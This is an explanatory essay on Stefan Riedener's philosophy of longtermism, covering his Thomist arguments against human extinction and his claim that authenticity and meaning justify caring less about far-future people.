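# Stefan Riedener on longtermism and the moral importance of humanity's future

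## The case for longtermism and Riedener's part in the debate

Stefan Riedener is a moral philosopher who has written on forgiveness, promises and gratitude and, since his doctorate, on questions relevant to humanity's distant future. The University of Bergen in Norway lists him as an associate professor in its philosophy department, and he previously worked at the University of Zurich. He has joined the debate about longtermism, which is roughly the view that improving the next thousands or even millions of years is a key moral priority of our time. He accepts that people should probably do much more for the far future than they do now, but he rejects the stronger claim that the far future should determine nearly everything we do.

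Riedener took his first degree in Zurich and then a master's and a doctorate at Oxford, just as effective altruism was emerging there. Members of this movement try to work out how to benefit others as much as possible and then act on the answer. In an interview for the University of Bergen's *Stefan Riedener wins Young Researcher's Prize 2024*, he recalled taking part in the movement and growing "more and more uneasy" about it. He now thinks that effective altruists try to view the world from outside, whereas human beings always stand somewhere in particular, with special relationships to some people, things and places.

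In his 2015 doctoral thesis, Riedener asked how someone should rank options when unsure which axiology is true. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes or options are better than which. He followed the thesis with articles in 2019 and 2020, and then with the book *Uncertain Values* (2021), where he asked whether a few axioms can justify one particular answer, expected value maximisation. This ranks options by their average value across the theories, weighted by how probable each theory is. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) asked how much it matters, on the ethics of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, that humanity should not drive itself extinct. The paper became a book chapter, *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective* (2022), although the University of Bergen's publication list dates it 2019.

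*Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* (2025) came next, and asks whether we may care less about people in the far future than about strangers alive today. Riedener put a draft online in 2023. The finished chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), which also contains the best-known defence of the view he attacks. He also guest-edited a symposium on longtermism in *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, Volume 12, Issue 1 (2025), and his introduction asks why the question interests philosophers at all.

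The paper on Aquinas first appeared in the working paper series of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that did much to make longtermism an academic subject. The institute opened in January 2018 with £2 million from the funder Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million more from two private philanthropists, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood. Their topics included the ethics of the long-term future, existential risk, animal welfare, artificial intelligence and charitable giving. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*, which doesn't include a reason for the closure. Its publications and research agendas remain online.

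### The standard argument

Riedener begins *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* with a choice for the United States. It could respond to Russia's attack on Ukraine by sending weapons or money or taking in refugees. Or it could spend on AI safety, which would slightly reduce the risk that an AI system goes out of control and does enormous harm. According to longtermism as he defines it, the decision depends almost exclusively on how it will affect the next millions of years, and what happens to Ukrainians over the coming decade matters little in itself.

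He reconstructs the argument for this view in four premises:

1. The long-term future concerns an enormous number of people. Humanity might settle the universe and survive for billions of years, or it might soon go extinct or dwindle to a small and miserable group. The difference might concern a septillion people, or 10²⁴.
2. People in the far future should matter to us just as much as our contemporaries do. If we can help someone, it makes no difference whether they are here or ten thousand kilometres away, and distance in time is no different.
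3. We can affect whether these people exist and how well they live. Nobody can predict such effects with confidence, but in very many situations some actions have a somewhat higher probability than others of improving the long-term future.
4. If we can expect to affect the existence and quality of life of billions or quadrillions of people, we typically ought to do it. This reason trumps almost any other, including our reasons to keep promises, to be loyal to friends and even to refrain from harming.

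A calculation connects the first premise to the third. A one-in-a-billion chance of affecting 10²⁴ people means affecting 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁴ = 10¹⁵ people, or a quadrillion, in expectation. Even if American aid were certain to help all 43 million Ukrainians, the gamble on the far future would affect about 23 million times as many people in expectation. It would stay ahead until its chance of success fell below roughly one in 23 quadrillion. This comparison counts only the number of people affected, so it treats saving a life and slightly improving one alike, but the gap is so large that a finer measure would have to be very different to reverse the result.

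The argument depends heavily on the figure of a septillion, however. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the number of future lives under several scenarios. They put it at 10¹⁴ if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, 10²⁷ if it spreads through the Solar System, and 10⁴⁵ if digital minds fill the Milky Way. In the first scenario, a one-in-a-billion chance affects only 100,000 people in expectation, and the case for helping the Ukrainians is much stronger. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we should go by the expected number of lives across all scenarios, which the largest ones dominate. Even a 0.01 per cent credence that biological humanity will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expectation.

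Greaves and MacAskill also think that society can do far better than one in a billion. They suggest, as a lower bound, that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would have a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If the catastrophe would cost all the lives in even the smallest future, 10¹⁴, that spending would save a billion lives in expectation. Anti-malarial bednets save a life for about $4,000, so a billion dollars spent on them would save about 250,000 people, if the programme could grow that large without losing efficiency. On these figures, spending on AI safety would save 4,000 times as many lives, even without assuming that humanity settles other galaxies. The weak point is then the probability, which nobody has measured, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves count such cost-effectiveness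 estimates among the weakest points in their case.

Riedener thinks the argument for longtermism can be made on any moral view that gives real weight to promoting expected total welfare, not just utilitarianism. Critics have denied that we have strong reasons to bring people into existence, that anyone should prefer a tiny chance of a vast payoff, or that we know enough about our long-term effects to act on them. Riedener grants the longtermist all three points. He disputes the second premise instead, arguing that caring equally about far-future people would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful.

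### Strong and weak longtermism

The word "longtermism" covers claims of very different strength. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt define weak longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is *the* key priority. Riedener's usage has shifted. In the symposium introduction, he uses the word for both views. In the chapter, he reserves it for the conclusion of the four premises, that we typically ought simply to do what is expectably best in the long term, with everything else serving at most to break ties. He concedes in a note that others would call this strong longtermism, and that his arguments may not undermine the weak view, depending on what a "key priority" amounts to. He also points out that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives roughly the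 same argument without the fourth premise, and so reaches a weaker conclusion.

Greaves and MacAskill split strong longtermism in another way, into an axiological thesis about how good our options are and a deontic thesis about what we ought to do. Both theses cover only "the most important decision situations facing agents today", by which they mean a society or an individual deciding how to spend money without being restricted to a particular cause, and an individual choosing a career. The axiological thesis is that in these situations, an option can be near-best overall only if it is also near-best for the far future and its far-future benefits are much larger than its near-future ones. They measure benefits as expected gains compared with wasting the money.

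Both halves follow from the claim that the largest far-future benefit available without net harm in the near future is many times the largest near-future benefit. Suppose these benefits are 10 and 1. The best option overall is then worth at least 10, and an option within 10 per cent of the best is worth at least 9. At most 1 of those 9 can come from the near future, so at least 8 must come from the far future. That is at least eight times the option's near-future benefit, and at least 80 per cent of the largest far-future benefit available without net harm in the near future.

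These claims about which options are best don't settle what anyone ought to do, because a person might be permitted, or even required, to pass up the best option. Greaves and MacAskill address this with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. They argue that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint rules it out and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They hold that the most important decisions today meet these conditions. It follows that in those decisions one ought to choose a near-best option, which, by the axiological thesis, is near-best for the far future.

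They foresee the reply that some kinds of value do not bear on duty. One version holds that tiny expected benefits to each of very many people never add up to an obligation. They answer that this would prove too much, since a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War also made only a tiny difference to any one other person, and may still have been obliged to fight. But they admit that their examples do not involve giving up a chance to save many identified people. Aid to Ukraine comes much closer to that.

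The view that Riedener attacks is stronger than these theses in two ways. First, it is meant to hold "typically", whereas Greaves and MacAskill call it possible but far from obvious that far-future effects dominate outside the situations they discuss. Greaves and Tarsney stress this gap in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They say the standard arguments establish at most that what we should do depends on far-future effects in a small set of choices, while many longtermists are drawn to the idea that this is true of nearly all choices. Second, under Riedener's fourth premise the far future can override even our reasons not to harm, whereas Greaves and MacAskill leave serious constraints in place and deny that the long-term good would justify atrocities.

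A defender could therefore complain that Riedener has chosen an easier target. The complaint has some force against his definition, but less against his example of a government choosing between refugees and AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill claim that their thesis applies to just this sort of decision about how a society spends its money. Riedener allows that longtermist actions would often do more good in expectation, but denies that we therefore ought to choose them, so he can reject their deontic thesis without disputing their axiology.

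Riedener also defines the far future differently from Greaves and MacAskill. For them, it begins after about a century. Riedener's "contemporaries" include people who will live within the next couple of hundred years, and his far-future people live ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now. Someone born in 2200 is therefore a far-future person by their definition but a contemporary by his.

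### The symposium of 2025

Riedener's introduction to the symposium is friendlier to longtermism than the chapter is. He calls the question mesmerising because he thinks it is important, difficult and deep. It is important because the answer affects how we should think, feel and act in many of our most momentous decisions. Whether to blow up all European hospitals is also important, but that question isn't absorbing because the answer is obvious. Longtermism is difficult because a simple-looking argument turns out to depend on contested assumptions in both ethics and empirical research. The storage of nuclear waste is important and difficult too, but it causes no philosophical vertigo. He thinks longtermism differs because it is also deep, in that it concerns how we understand ourselves and our place in the history of the universe.

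He then lists the published objections. Andreas Mogensen and Christian Tarsney have examined whether we are too clueless about the far future to act for its sake, Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that our actions make no relevant difference to it, and David Thorstad has questioned the assumptions about risk and population in the standard calculations. Petra Kosonen's work raises the charge of fanaticism, that the argument lets tiny probabilities of huge payoffs determine our choices. Others ask whether the view demands too much of us, or whether it would change much in practice. Alice Crary accuses longtermists of being too relaxed about present problems and the present political system, and Peter Singer is among those who find the view potentially dangerous. Riedener adds his own objection, that longtermism threatens the integrity and meaningfulness of our lives, which is one of the few that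 would still apply if longtermists had every probability right.

Most of the papers in the symposium instead ask what follows if we keep a concern for the far future but change the views that usually accompany it. Nikhil Venkatesh argues that concern for long-term welfare counts against capitalism. Future people cannot take part in today's markets, so prices do not reflect their interests, and investors discount distant returns more steeply than a longtermist should. Taxes and subsidies could correct some of this, but a powerful capitalist elite may be able to block them, and Venkatesh sees this as a reason to build a predominantly non-capitalist system.

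The moral starting point there is still welfare, and only the politics are unusual. Richard Friedrich Runge instead starts from Aristotelian virtue, and his account doesn't require anyone to maximise total welfare. On his account, a good member of a species lives in a way that allows the species to survive. Because humans can live almost anywhere, they meet every kind of threat, so a good human must be disposed to respond to many kinds of risk, including risks to distant generations.

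Rex Lee starts from anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong because it exposes them to life's harms without their consent. Lee concludes that we owe future people compensation as victims, not just help. In Lee's view, we owe less to more distant generations, and helping the people who will exist has lexical priority over making sure that anyone will exist, so no amount of the second can outweigh the first.

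Lee's view differs greatly from the strong longtermism of the four premises, because it favours nearer generations and treats extinction as one way to end the wrong of procreation. A total utilitarian would call extinction a disaster. Someone who finds both theories partly credible has to weigh a loss according to one against a gain according to the other.

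## Why human extinction would matter on Aquinas's ethics, 2021 to 2022

Anyone who is unsure which moral theory is true needs to know what each theory implies about human extinction. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener illustrates what utilitarianism implies by imagining that humanity survives for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living for a hundred years. That makes 10⁹ ÷ 100 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁷ future lives. A utilitarian should therefore value shifting a millionth of a percentage point of probability (10⁻⁸) from extinction to this future as highly as saving a billion (10⁹) people for certain.

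Riedener uses this calculation as a point of contrast. He asks whether Christians who follow Thomas Aquinas, and who don't simply add up welfare, have reason to care as much about extinction. He concludes that they do, though for different reasons. His conclusion depends on roughly Thomist premises. He suggests that many Christians today accept these premises in some form, but he doesn't argue that they are true.

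Riedener also considers only human-caused extinction without successors, which leaves out asteroid strikes, a future of lasting misery and our replacement by another form of intelligence. He asks whether humanity as a whole ought to reduce the risk, rather than whether any one person ought to. He admits that it is controversial whether humanity can act collectively in this sense, but he finds the idea plausible and thinks Aquinas assumed it.

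### Three arguments from Aquinas

Aquinas thought that God's reason governs the universe and that we ought to follow God's plan. He thought we can't know this plan directly but can detect it in our natural inclinations, and he called what we learn this way the natural law. Humans are inclined to preserve themselves, as all things are, and to have and raise offspring, as other animals are. Their reason also inclines them to seek the truth about God. Aquinas thought individuals may remain celibate because the duty to procreate falls on the multitude, not on each person.

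If humanity drove itself extinct, the multitude would fail in this duty. Riedener calls the failure collective, because the whole species would fall short and not just a few members. He also calls it comprehensive, because we have to survive to achieve anything else that belongs to our natural end. It would be irreversible, since nobody would be left to try again. He concludes that it would be a total moral failure of our species.

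Aquinas drew stricter rules from the natural law. He condemned any sex that people know to be infertile, and Riedener reads him as permitting a childless life only for the sake of contemplating truth. Riedener expects many Christians to reject both rules and thinks they can do so without giving up natural law. Social, emotional and athletic goods may belong to the human end as much as contemplation does, and sex may serve to bond couples as well as to produce children. But he argues that natural law, however liberally Christians read it, could hardly permit the species to eradicate itself. When the paper became a chapter in Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer's *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), he added a reply to the objection that a species, like a person, might naturally die at some point, and that it can be wrong to prolong its life beyond that. Riedener answers that species do not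 age and seem to have no natural endpoint.

The word "total" is still too strong. Past generations have raised children and sought the truth, and extinction would not undo that. It also would not keep the dead from the knowledge of God that Aquinas expected in the next life. Riedener partly allows for this by limiting his claim about comprehensive failure to this life.

Riedener's argument from humility is that human-caused extinction would involve pride. Following Augustine, Aquinas regarded pride as the most grievous sin, and he understood it as a desire for more excellence than God has assigned to us. Riedener argues that we would probably fall victim to a technology such as nuclear weapons or artificial intelligence because we had overestimated our control of it. Causing our own extinction would also amount to a decision over life and death, which Aquinas reserved for God, and it might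 prevent quadrillions of lives.

Aquinas inferred from God's authority that suicide is always wrong, and that abortion is wrong once the soul has entered the body, but he accepted the death penalty. Riedener thinks Christians can disagree with Aquinas on all of this. For example, suicide in extreme pain might express self-love, which God commands, so we might think God has authorised it. Aquinas himself held that a person who kills an innocent man at God's command does not sin. Whatever Christians decide about such cases, Riedener argues, building a technology that accidentally causes human extinction seems incompatible with humility.

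The charge of overconfidence is more convincing than the charge of usurping God's decision, because people who destroy themselves by accident haven't decided who should live. Riedener reaches his quadrillions only by assuming that we overstep our authority when we actively prevent someone from coming into existence, just as we do when we kill. That assumption also makes contraception suspect, though he suggests some ways to excuse it, such as love for a partner or for children one couldn't look after. If a Christian rejects the assumption, the presumption extends only to the deaths of the last generation. Killing them would still be terribly wrong, but Riedener sets this aside at the start because it would be wrong whether or not it led to extinction.

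Aquinas also held that humans are the most valuable creatures in the physical world, because only we and the angels can know the truth about God. For him, a planet of flourishing societies differs in kind from one where a single lizard enjoys the sun, whereas for a utilitarian it differs only in degree. He thought the perfection of the universe depends on its containing various kinds of goodness, so human extinction would be a loss that no number of such lizards could make up for. Aquinas added that everything else exists for our sake, so that someone who kills another person's ox wrongs at most the owner. Riedener hopes that Christians will reject this, and suggests that "dominion" over animals means caring for them with love and respect.

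Because this value is a matter of kind, the argument hardly depends on how many people there are. A few thousand humans would preserve the value as surely as 10 billion would, so it gives us a strong reason to prevent extinction but little reason to want 10¹⁷ future lives instead of 10¹⁴. Numbers might matter more if Christian charity required us to increase total welfare by creating happy people, but Riedener thinks it more likely requires us to benefit the people there are. His three arguments are at least logically independent, so a Christian who doubts that our inclinations reveal God's law can still believe that the universe would lose something irreplaceable if humanity died out.

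### Would God let humanity die out?

Aquinas's God is all-knowing, all-powerful and loving, so a Christian might conclude that God won't let us go extinct, or will let it happen only for the best. Riedener replies that Christians may trust that even road accidents have some place in God's plan, but they still ought to stop at red lights and check their brakes. He sees no reason to treat extinction differently. If all the misery we know of is compatible with providence, extinction may be too. The published version adds the biblical story of Esther, whose cousin Mordecai seems to believe that the Jewish people will survive whatever she does, yet urges her to try to prevent their genocide.

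Dominic Roser is less sure that trust in God should leave our precautions unchanged. In *Effective altruism as Egyptian gold for Christians* (2022), Roser mostly welcomes effective altruism but finds a tension between effective altruists' wish to take control and the Christian practice of letting go. In *Control or surrender*, an article adapted from that chapter, he cites Gideon, whom God told to fight with 300 men although 32,000 were available. Roser reasons that God knows more than we do, and that giving up some control may teach us trust and humility. He thinks this attitude must have some effect on what Christians do. But he also says that Christianity affirms planning, and that for most people the realistic alternative to planning is thoughtlessness, not trust in God.

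In 2021, Riedener wasn't sure whether Roser disagreed with him. By 2022, he took Roser to imply that Christians may take considerably fewer precautions against existential risks than atheists. He calls this position unstable, because God's existence should either leave the need for caution unchanged or remove it entirely. But the Bible seems to allow for partial trust, since Gideon still went to war, with a smaller army. Riedener has a better fallback reply, that his practical conclusion would arguably still hold if we had limited trust in events. If extinction would be as bad as he argues, even reduced caution would probably require much more than we do now.

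In *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, Wyg (2022), a Catholic priest and doctoral student in theology at Durham, goes further than Riedener in revising the tradition. Wyg notes that Aquinas thought a cosmos without humans impossible, and argues that theology must now take the possibility seriously. Wyg draws on theologians who hold that when history ends depends partly on what people do. Some early Christians believed that their prayers could delay the end. Wyg compares humanity to a young person who has a vocation but is free to squander it. On this view, extinction might be a human failure and not the end that God had planned.

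A former Catholic who commented on the article replied that Christianity can't accommodate this idea. The creeds say that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, so some people must still be alive when he does. Wyg answered that individuals can fail to be saved despite God's providence, and that a species might fail similarly. But the analogy is incomplete, because scripture warns that some individuals will be lost but seems to promise that there will be people to meet Christ.

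Riedener's biblical evidence doesn't resolve the difficulty. He cites the Book of Revelation, where nations gather for war shortly before the earth and the heavens vanish. But fire from heaven destroys the armies in the verse after they gather, so humans don't bring about the end themselves. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, did say that humanity has brought the current threat of extinction upon itself, according to Catholic Outlook's *Vatican Meeting on "The End of the World"*. A Christian who is certain that humanity will last until Christ returns can accept Riedener's account of why extinction would be bad and still deny that it could happen before then, but anyone less certain has reason to guard against it.

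### From carelessness to a perfect duty

Nobody is likely to intend human extinction, even if it is possible. Aquinas introduced the doctrine of double effect, on which we may sometimes cause a harm that we foresee but do not intend. For instance, someone may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own life. Riedener replies that good intentions don't excuse everything. A lecturer must not speed through a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time. Aquinas, too, held that a person who kills without having taken "due care" is in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide. Whether we may accept a foreseen harm depends on how good the intended result is, how bad the harm is, and whether we could get the same result more safely. Riedener thinks we could keep most of the benefits of dangerous technologies while reducing the risks, and that carrying on as we are is therefore like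 speeding through the crossing.

Riedener departs from Aquinas here. Our technologies might cause extinction but are not certain to, and Aquinas wrote that unforeseen consequences which follow only "by accident and seldom" don't make an action worse. Riedener says this can't be right, because it is wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they kill a passer-by in only 5 per cent of cases. He suggests that Thomists today would use expected value or something like it. The correction is sensible, but the argument depends on it whenever the risk is small, and a strict follower of Aquinas could reject it.

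The last objection is that Christians should care first for people close to them. Aquinas said we should love neighbours more if they are more closely connected to us. In the volume Roser and colleagues edited, Jakub Synowiec argues that our neighbours are the people we can personally affect, which includes everyone alive today but nobody in the far future. Riedener can accept such limits on charity, because he thinks reducing extinction risk is a way of making sure we don't do wrong, rather than a form of charity. This duty doesn't weaken with time, because an action that will kill someone in a thousand years is just as wrong, other things equal, as one that will kill someone next month.

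Riedener calls this a perfect negative duty. It is negative because it forbids something, and perfect because it doesn't let us choose when and how far to comply, as the duty to help others does. A utilitarian would weigh safety research against aid to the poor, but on Riedener's view Christians must not weigh them in this way, and generosity elsewhere can't make up for carelessness with humanity's survival. The same ethics also restricts how people may reduce the risk of extinction. A utilitarian should presumably kill an innocent scientist if that would reduce the risk enough, whereas a Thomist generally may not kill, lie or steal for this purpose. Riedener expects this restriction to matter little in practice, since research and work for peace require none of these acts.

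In the comparison with driving, a driver can avoid endangering pedestrians by staying at home. Likewise, the people who build a dangerous technology could fulfil their negative duty by stopping, and someone who has no part in it doesn't obviously violate any such duty by refusing to pay for safety research. Riedener's collective standpoint helps here, because if humanity as a whole is the driver and won't stop, it must check its brakes, for example through research and treaties. But Riedener sets aside what individuals ought to do, and then concludes that Thomist Christians have very strong reasons to donate, do research and campaign, without explaining how a duty of all humanity becomes a reason for each of them.

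Charity is also hard to exclude from the argument. No precaution would eliminate the risk, so the duty can only be to take due care, and how much care is due depends partly on what the technology would achieve. If it would produce new medicines, the needs of the sick count when we decide how cautious to be. The argument therefore supports demands on those who create the risks more strongly than it supports asking everyone else to fund prevention.

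### Versions without God

Asteroids raise a related problem, because nobody violates a negative duty by failing to deflect one. Riedener suggests that letting a natural disaster wipe us out would still be a large moral failure, though perhaps a less serious one. In *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism*, written for a symposium that Riedener edited, Runge (2024) offers a reason that doesn't depend on God. Runge follows philosophers such as Philippa Foot, who hold that a living thing is good or defective by the standard of its species' form of life. A description of that form sets a valid standard only if the species could survive by living up to it. "A pair of mute swans lays one egg in a lifetime" can't be part of the description, because the population would halve with each generation.

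A thousand years ago, extinction by asteroid would have been an accident, like the fastest deer in a herd stepping into the only trap in the forest. Today it would be more like a deer failing to notice a wolf, because humans survive by using reason and know that asteroids sometimes hit the Earth. To extend the argument to later generations, Runge imagines Martians who raise children but are programmed to kill their grandchildren. Such a trait can't belong to a valid form of life, and on this account neither can a way of thinking that knowingly leaves our distant descendants no chance to survive.

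The account demands much less than the utilitarian calculation. A small population might be enough, even in hard conditions, if it could last and its members could live virtuously. A good person may also sometimes give money to a homeless stranger instead of to an organisation that reduces existential risks. Extending the account to the far future is its least secure step. Runge doesn't think that a bird is defective because its species will die out centuries later, but he holds that humans differ because they can foresee and influence their descendants' fate. This ability explains how we could act for our descendants' sake, but Runge also needs the premise that a human who doesn't is defective.

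Riedener sketches a secular version of his case. The arguments from natural law and humility are essentially a form of perfectionism, the view that we ought to fulfil our role and accept its limits. One can hold this view, or believe in humanity's special value, without believing in God. In 2025, Riedener returned to the related idea that it is valuable for our species to fulfil its potential. But not every secular theory allows for such reasons. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that under contractualism, which roughly bases morality on principles that each person could accept, extinction can be wrong because of the suffering, death and psychological trauma it would cause, but not because of the loss of rational life or of people who would have been born.

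Riedener leaves open what his arguments imply if humanity turned itself into an artificial intelligence. We would fail to preserve the human species, but we might fulfil our nature by perfecting our ingenuity. Interfering with the nature of a species might be prideful, or within our proper powers. The argument from humanity's special value could even support the change, because Aquinas based our dignity on our intellect, and the universe might become more valuable if we were replaced by beings that could know the truth about God better than we can.

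## Reasons to care less about far-future people, 2022 to 2026

The standard argument for longtermism depends on how many people will live, unlike Riedener's case against extinction based on Aquinas's ethics. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener disputes the premise that we should care equally about far-future people, but not the numbers. Most of us already care more about Ukrainians than about our distant descendants, and he looks for a justification of this that is strong enough to affect his opening choice between aid to Ukraine and AI safety.

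### Why distance in time is not enough

The simplest justification is a pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less just because it comes later. Even a slight preference compounds to a large effect over time. If a good is 99.99 per cent as important as the same good a year earlier, a good in a million years has only 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, of the weight it would have today. The interests of even a septillion people living then would not outweigh ours. The same rate has much less effect over shorter periods, so people in ten thousand years, whom Riedener also counts as far-future people, would keep about 37 per cent of their weight.

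Riedener rejects caring less about people merely because they live later, since time itself doesn't seem to matter. If the universe were to freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, your partner's birthday "tomorrow" would be a millennium away, but you would have no less reason to buy a present today.

Perhaps distance in time matters only because it goes along with weaker relationships. In 2022, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen developed a version of this idea based on kinship. We ought to care more about people the more closely we are related to them, and the current generation as a whole may be less closely related to generations further in the future, just as you are less closely related to your great-grandchildren than to your grandchildren. Mogensen didn't use the idea against longtermism, and Riedener doubts that anyone could. Even your most distant descendants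 are at least as closely related to you as unrelated people are, and we ought to care considerably about unrelated people. Because all humans share ancestors, Riedener imagines that half of humanity descends from human-like aliens who arrived long ago. We should still care about them, and a chance to help a quadrillion of them would seem more pressing than almost anything else.

Riedener needs a reason to care less about far-future people than about a stranger who is alive today. Gratitude, compensation and friendship do not provide one. Many contemporaries have benefited us through the global economy, and we have harmed many others, but these ties give us reasons to care more about some people than about strangers.

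### Acting for goods we can't appreciate

Riedener makes two assumptions, both of which he believes but acknowledges as limitations. The first is an objective list theory of welfare, which says that a life goes well at least partly because it contains several objective goods, such as friendship, achievement and virtue. The second is that far-future lives will differ radically from ours in ways we can't foresee, and that our influence on them is extremely indirect. Longtermists often stress these differences too. Toby Ord, for example, writes that our descendants might discover entirely new categories of value. To illustrate, Riedener invents "schmusic", which performers make by moving magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields, and a "merging" of persons that would be the ultimate form of friendship or sex.

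Riedener introduces authenticity with the example of Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne. One day she admits to herself that she finds meditation tedious, has never felt the clarity of mind she praises, and doesn't really understand the philosophy. She feels at home in her modern dance classes. Riedener thinks Leah's life is inauthentic and that, other things equal, she has more reason to dance. On his definition, acting in response to something's value is inauthentic to the extent that one doesn't genuinely appreciate that value. To genuinely appreciate it, one must have fitting feelings, desires or beliefs because of whatever makes the thing valuable. Someone who has lost their sense of taste to COVID can't genuinely appreciate a soup, even if they compliment the cook. The compliment needn't be morally wrong, since Riedener claims only that inauthenticity gives us a reason against an action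 or weakens our reasons for it.

On an objective list theory, caring about future people's welfare means caring about the goods in their lives. We can't appreciate a good like schmusic, and we don't know whether future lives will include it. People who donate to Oxfam don't know exactly how they will help, but they know what kinds of goods their money makes possible and can care about each of them. Someone who acts for people in a million years can care only that their lives go well, without knowing what that will involve. Philosophers call concern for the particular goods *de re* and concern for welfare in the abstract *de dicto*. Some would call *de dicto* concern a fetish that we have no reason to indulge. Riedener thinks we have some reason to care about welfare as such, but that acting on this concern alone is deeply inauthentic. He compares it to celebrating Derek Parfit's *Reasons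 and Persons* without knowing whether it is a philosophy book, a painting or an orphanage.

A longtermist might reply that the basic goods will persist even if their forms change. Early humans couldn't have imagined a video call, but they would have understood the need for company. Riedener addresses a similar reply in a note. He thinks it is inauthentic to promote Arnold Schoenberg's music, if you find it unnerving, because it is art and you love Frida Kahlo's paintings. His reason is that art in general gets its value from particular works, not the other way round. This answer works better for art than for basic needs. We can care that a stranger isn't lonely, hungry or afraid without sharing her taste in music, and these conditions will probably remain bad for anyone who can still experience them.

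Pain is an even harder case for him. He concedes that if hedonism were true, so that only pleasure and pain mattered to welfare, we could care authentically about far-future pleasure. But an objective list can include pleasure and pain too. The sample list in *The good life as the life in touch with the good* (Lovett and Riedener 2024) counts pleasure as a good and pain as a bad. So even on an objective list theory, we can care *de re* about sparing far-future people agony. With a septillion people at stake, that part of their welfare alone might revive the standard argument. The appeal to authenticity is therefore less convincing against preventing a miserable future than against securing a splendid one.

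### Helping by accident

Authenticity concerns how we respond to goods, while for Riedener meaning concerns how we bring them about. In his example, Egan donates sperm in Buenos Aires, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, alone. She teaches Imani environmentalist virtues, encourages her to play the accordion and helps her through crises in her friendships. At fifty, Imani finds Egan. He is delighted and says that Imani's good life gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's.

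Riedener thinks Egan is wrong, but it isn't easy to say why. Imani's life was a consequence of what both Egan and Djamila did. Egan may also have expected a child like her, if he had good data on the sperm bank's children. Djamila made a larger causal contribution, but this doesn't explain the difference either. Egan could have affected Imani deeply just by accident, if he had hailed a taxi that would otherwise have run her over, caused the pub quarrel where her future husband's parents met, and fired an employee who later gave her the job of her life.

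On the manifestation account of meaning, a life is meaningful, at least partly, to the extent that it promotes valuable things whose value expresses who one is as a person. If you drop a friend's vase and your friend finds a lost bracelet while picking up the pieces, the shattering manifests the vase's fragility, but the discovery is only an accidental result. Imani's virtues and friendships manifest Djamila's character but not that of Egan, who is like a patron who pays a sculptor. Riedener doubts that effort or enjoyment would make Egan's life as meaningful as Djamila's. Even if Egan had spent 18 years trekking to a remote sperm bank and then followed Imani's every step online, his life would seem considerably less meaningful than hers. The same applies to bad results. If Imani were miserable because of Djamila's carelessness, this would take more meaning from Djamila's life than from Egan's.

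The account comes from Riedener's work with the philosopher Adam Lovett. The chapter cites three of their joint manuscripts, which they published in 2024 and 2025. In *Commonsense morality and contact with value*, Lovett and Riedener (2024) start from dispositions, such as the solubility of salt. When salt dissolves because it is soluble and in water, the dissolving "actualises" its solubility. They then extend the idea using grounding, a relation in which one fact explains another without causing it. One fact manifests another if the first actualises the second, or if it does so once we replace either fact with one that it grounds or that grounds it. For example, a painting's beauty grounds its disposition to move people. A viewer's delight actualises that disposition and so manifests the beauty, even if beauty isn't itself a disposition.

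Lovett and Riedener say that you are in contact with a value when it is manifest in you or you are manifest in it. They propose that contact strengthens your reasons to respond to a value, and that you also have reason to seek contact with good things and avoid contact with bad ones. They use these principles to explain why we should keep promises, show gratitude, compensate people we have wronged and avoid doing harm. In *Touching the Good*, Lovett and Riedener (2025) apply the first of these principles to the passage of time. On their view, you should care more about a trip to Mexico next week than about a trip to the Vatican in fifty years, because next week's hikes and parties will manifest more of your present character.

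Lovett and Riedener apply this idea to events in one's own life, and it couldn't by itself provide the discount that Riedener needs to undermine longtermism. Contact gives us extra reason to care about someone, but a far-future person with whom we have no contact would still matter as much as any stranger. The argument from kinship faced the same problem. The chapter has to rely instead on our reason to seek contact with good things.

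Someone who invests in AI safety might help to bring about a marvellous life in a million years. That life would manifest the investor's forethought to a minimal degree, but the investor couldn't have aimed at the particular goods in it, and it would also depend on countless other causes. Riedener compares the investor to a Neanderthal ancestor, whose life surely gained more meaning from the warmth she gave her children than from our enjoyment of classical music. He adds in a note that longtermists will never see the results of their work, which may deprive them of another source of meaning.

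The comparison with contemporaries is less clear. Riedener says Oxfam donors know relatively well what their money might do and can help comparatively directly. But a donor who pays others to help strangers resembles Egan more than Djamila. Someone who spends a career on AI safety may express far more of her talent and character than that donor does, even if she can't foresee whom her work will benefit.

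### Can enough people outweigh a meaningful life?

Riedener argues that morality can't require us to ignore concerns about our own authenticity entirely, so we may at least sometimes give our contemporaries some priority. This is his answer to the worry that weighing one's own authenticity against other people's lives is self-indulgent. He draws on Bernard Williams, who argued that impartial morality threatens our integrity, and on Karl Marx's idea that workers can become alienated from what they produce.

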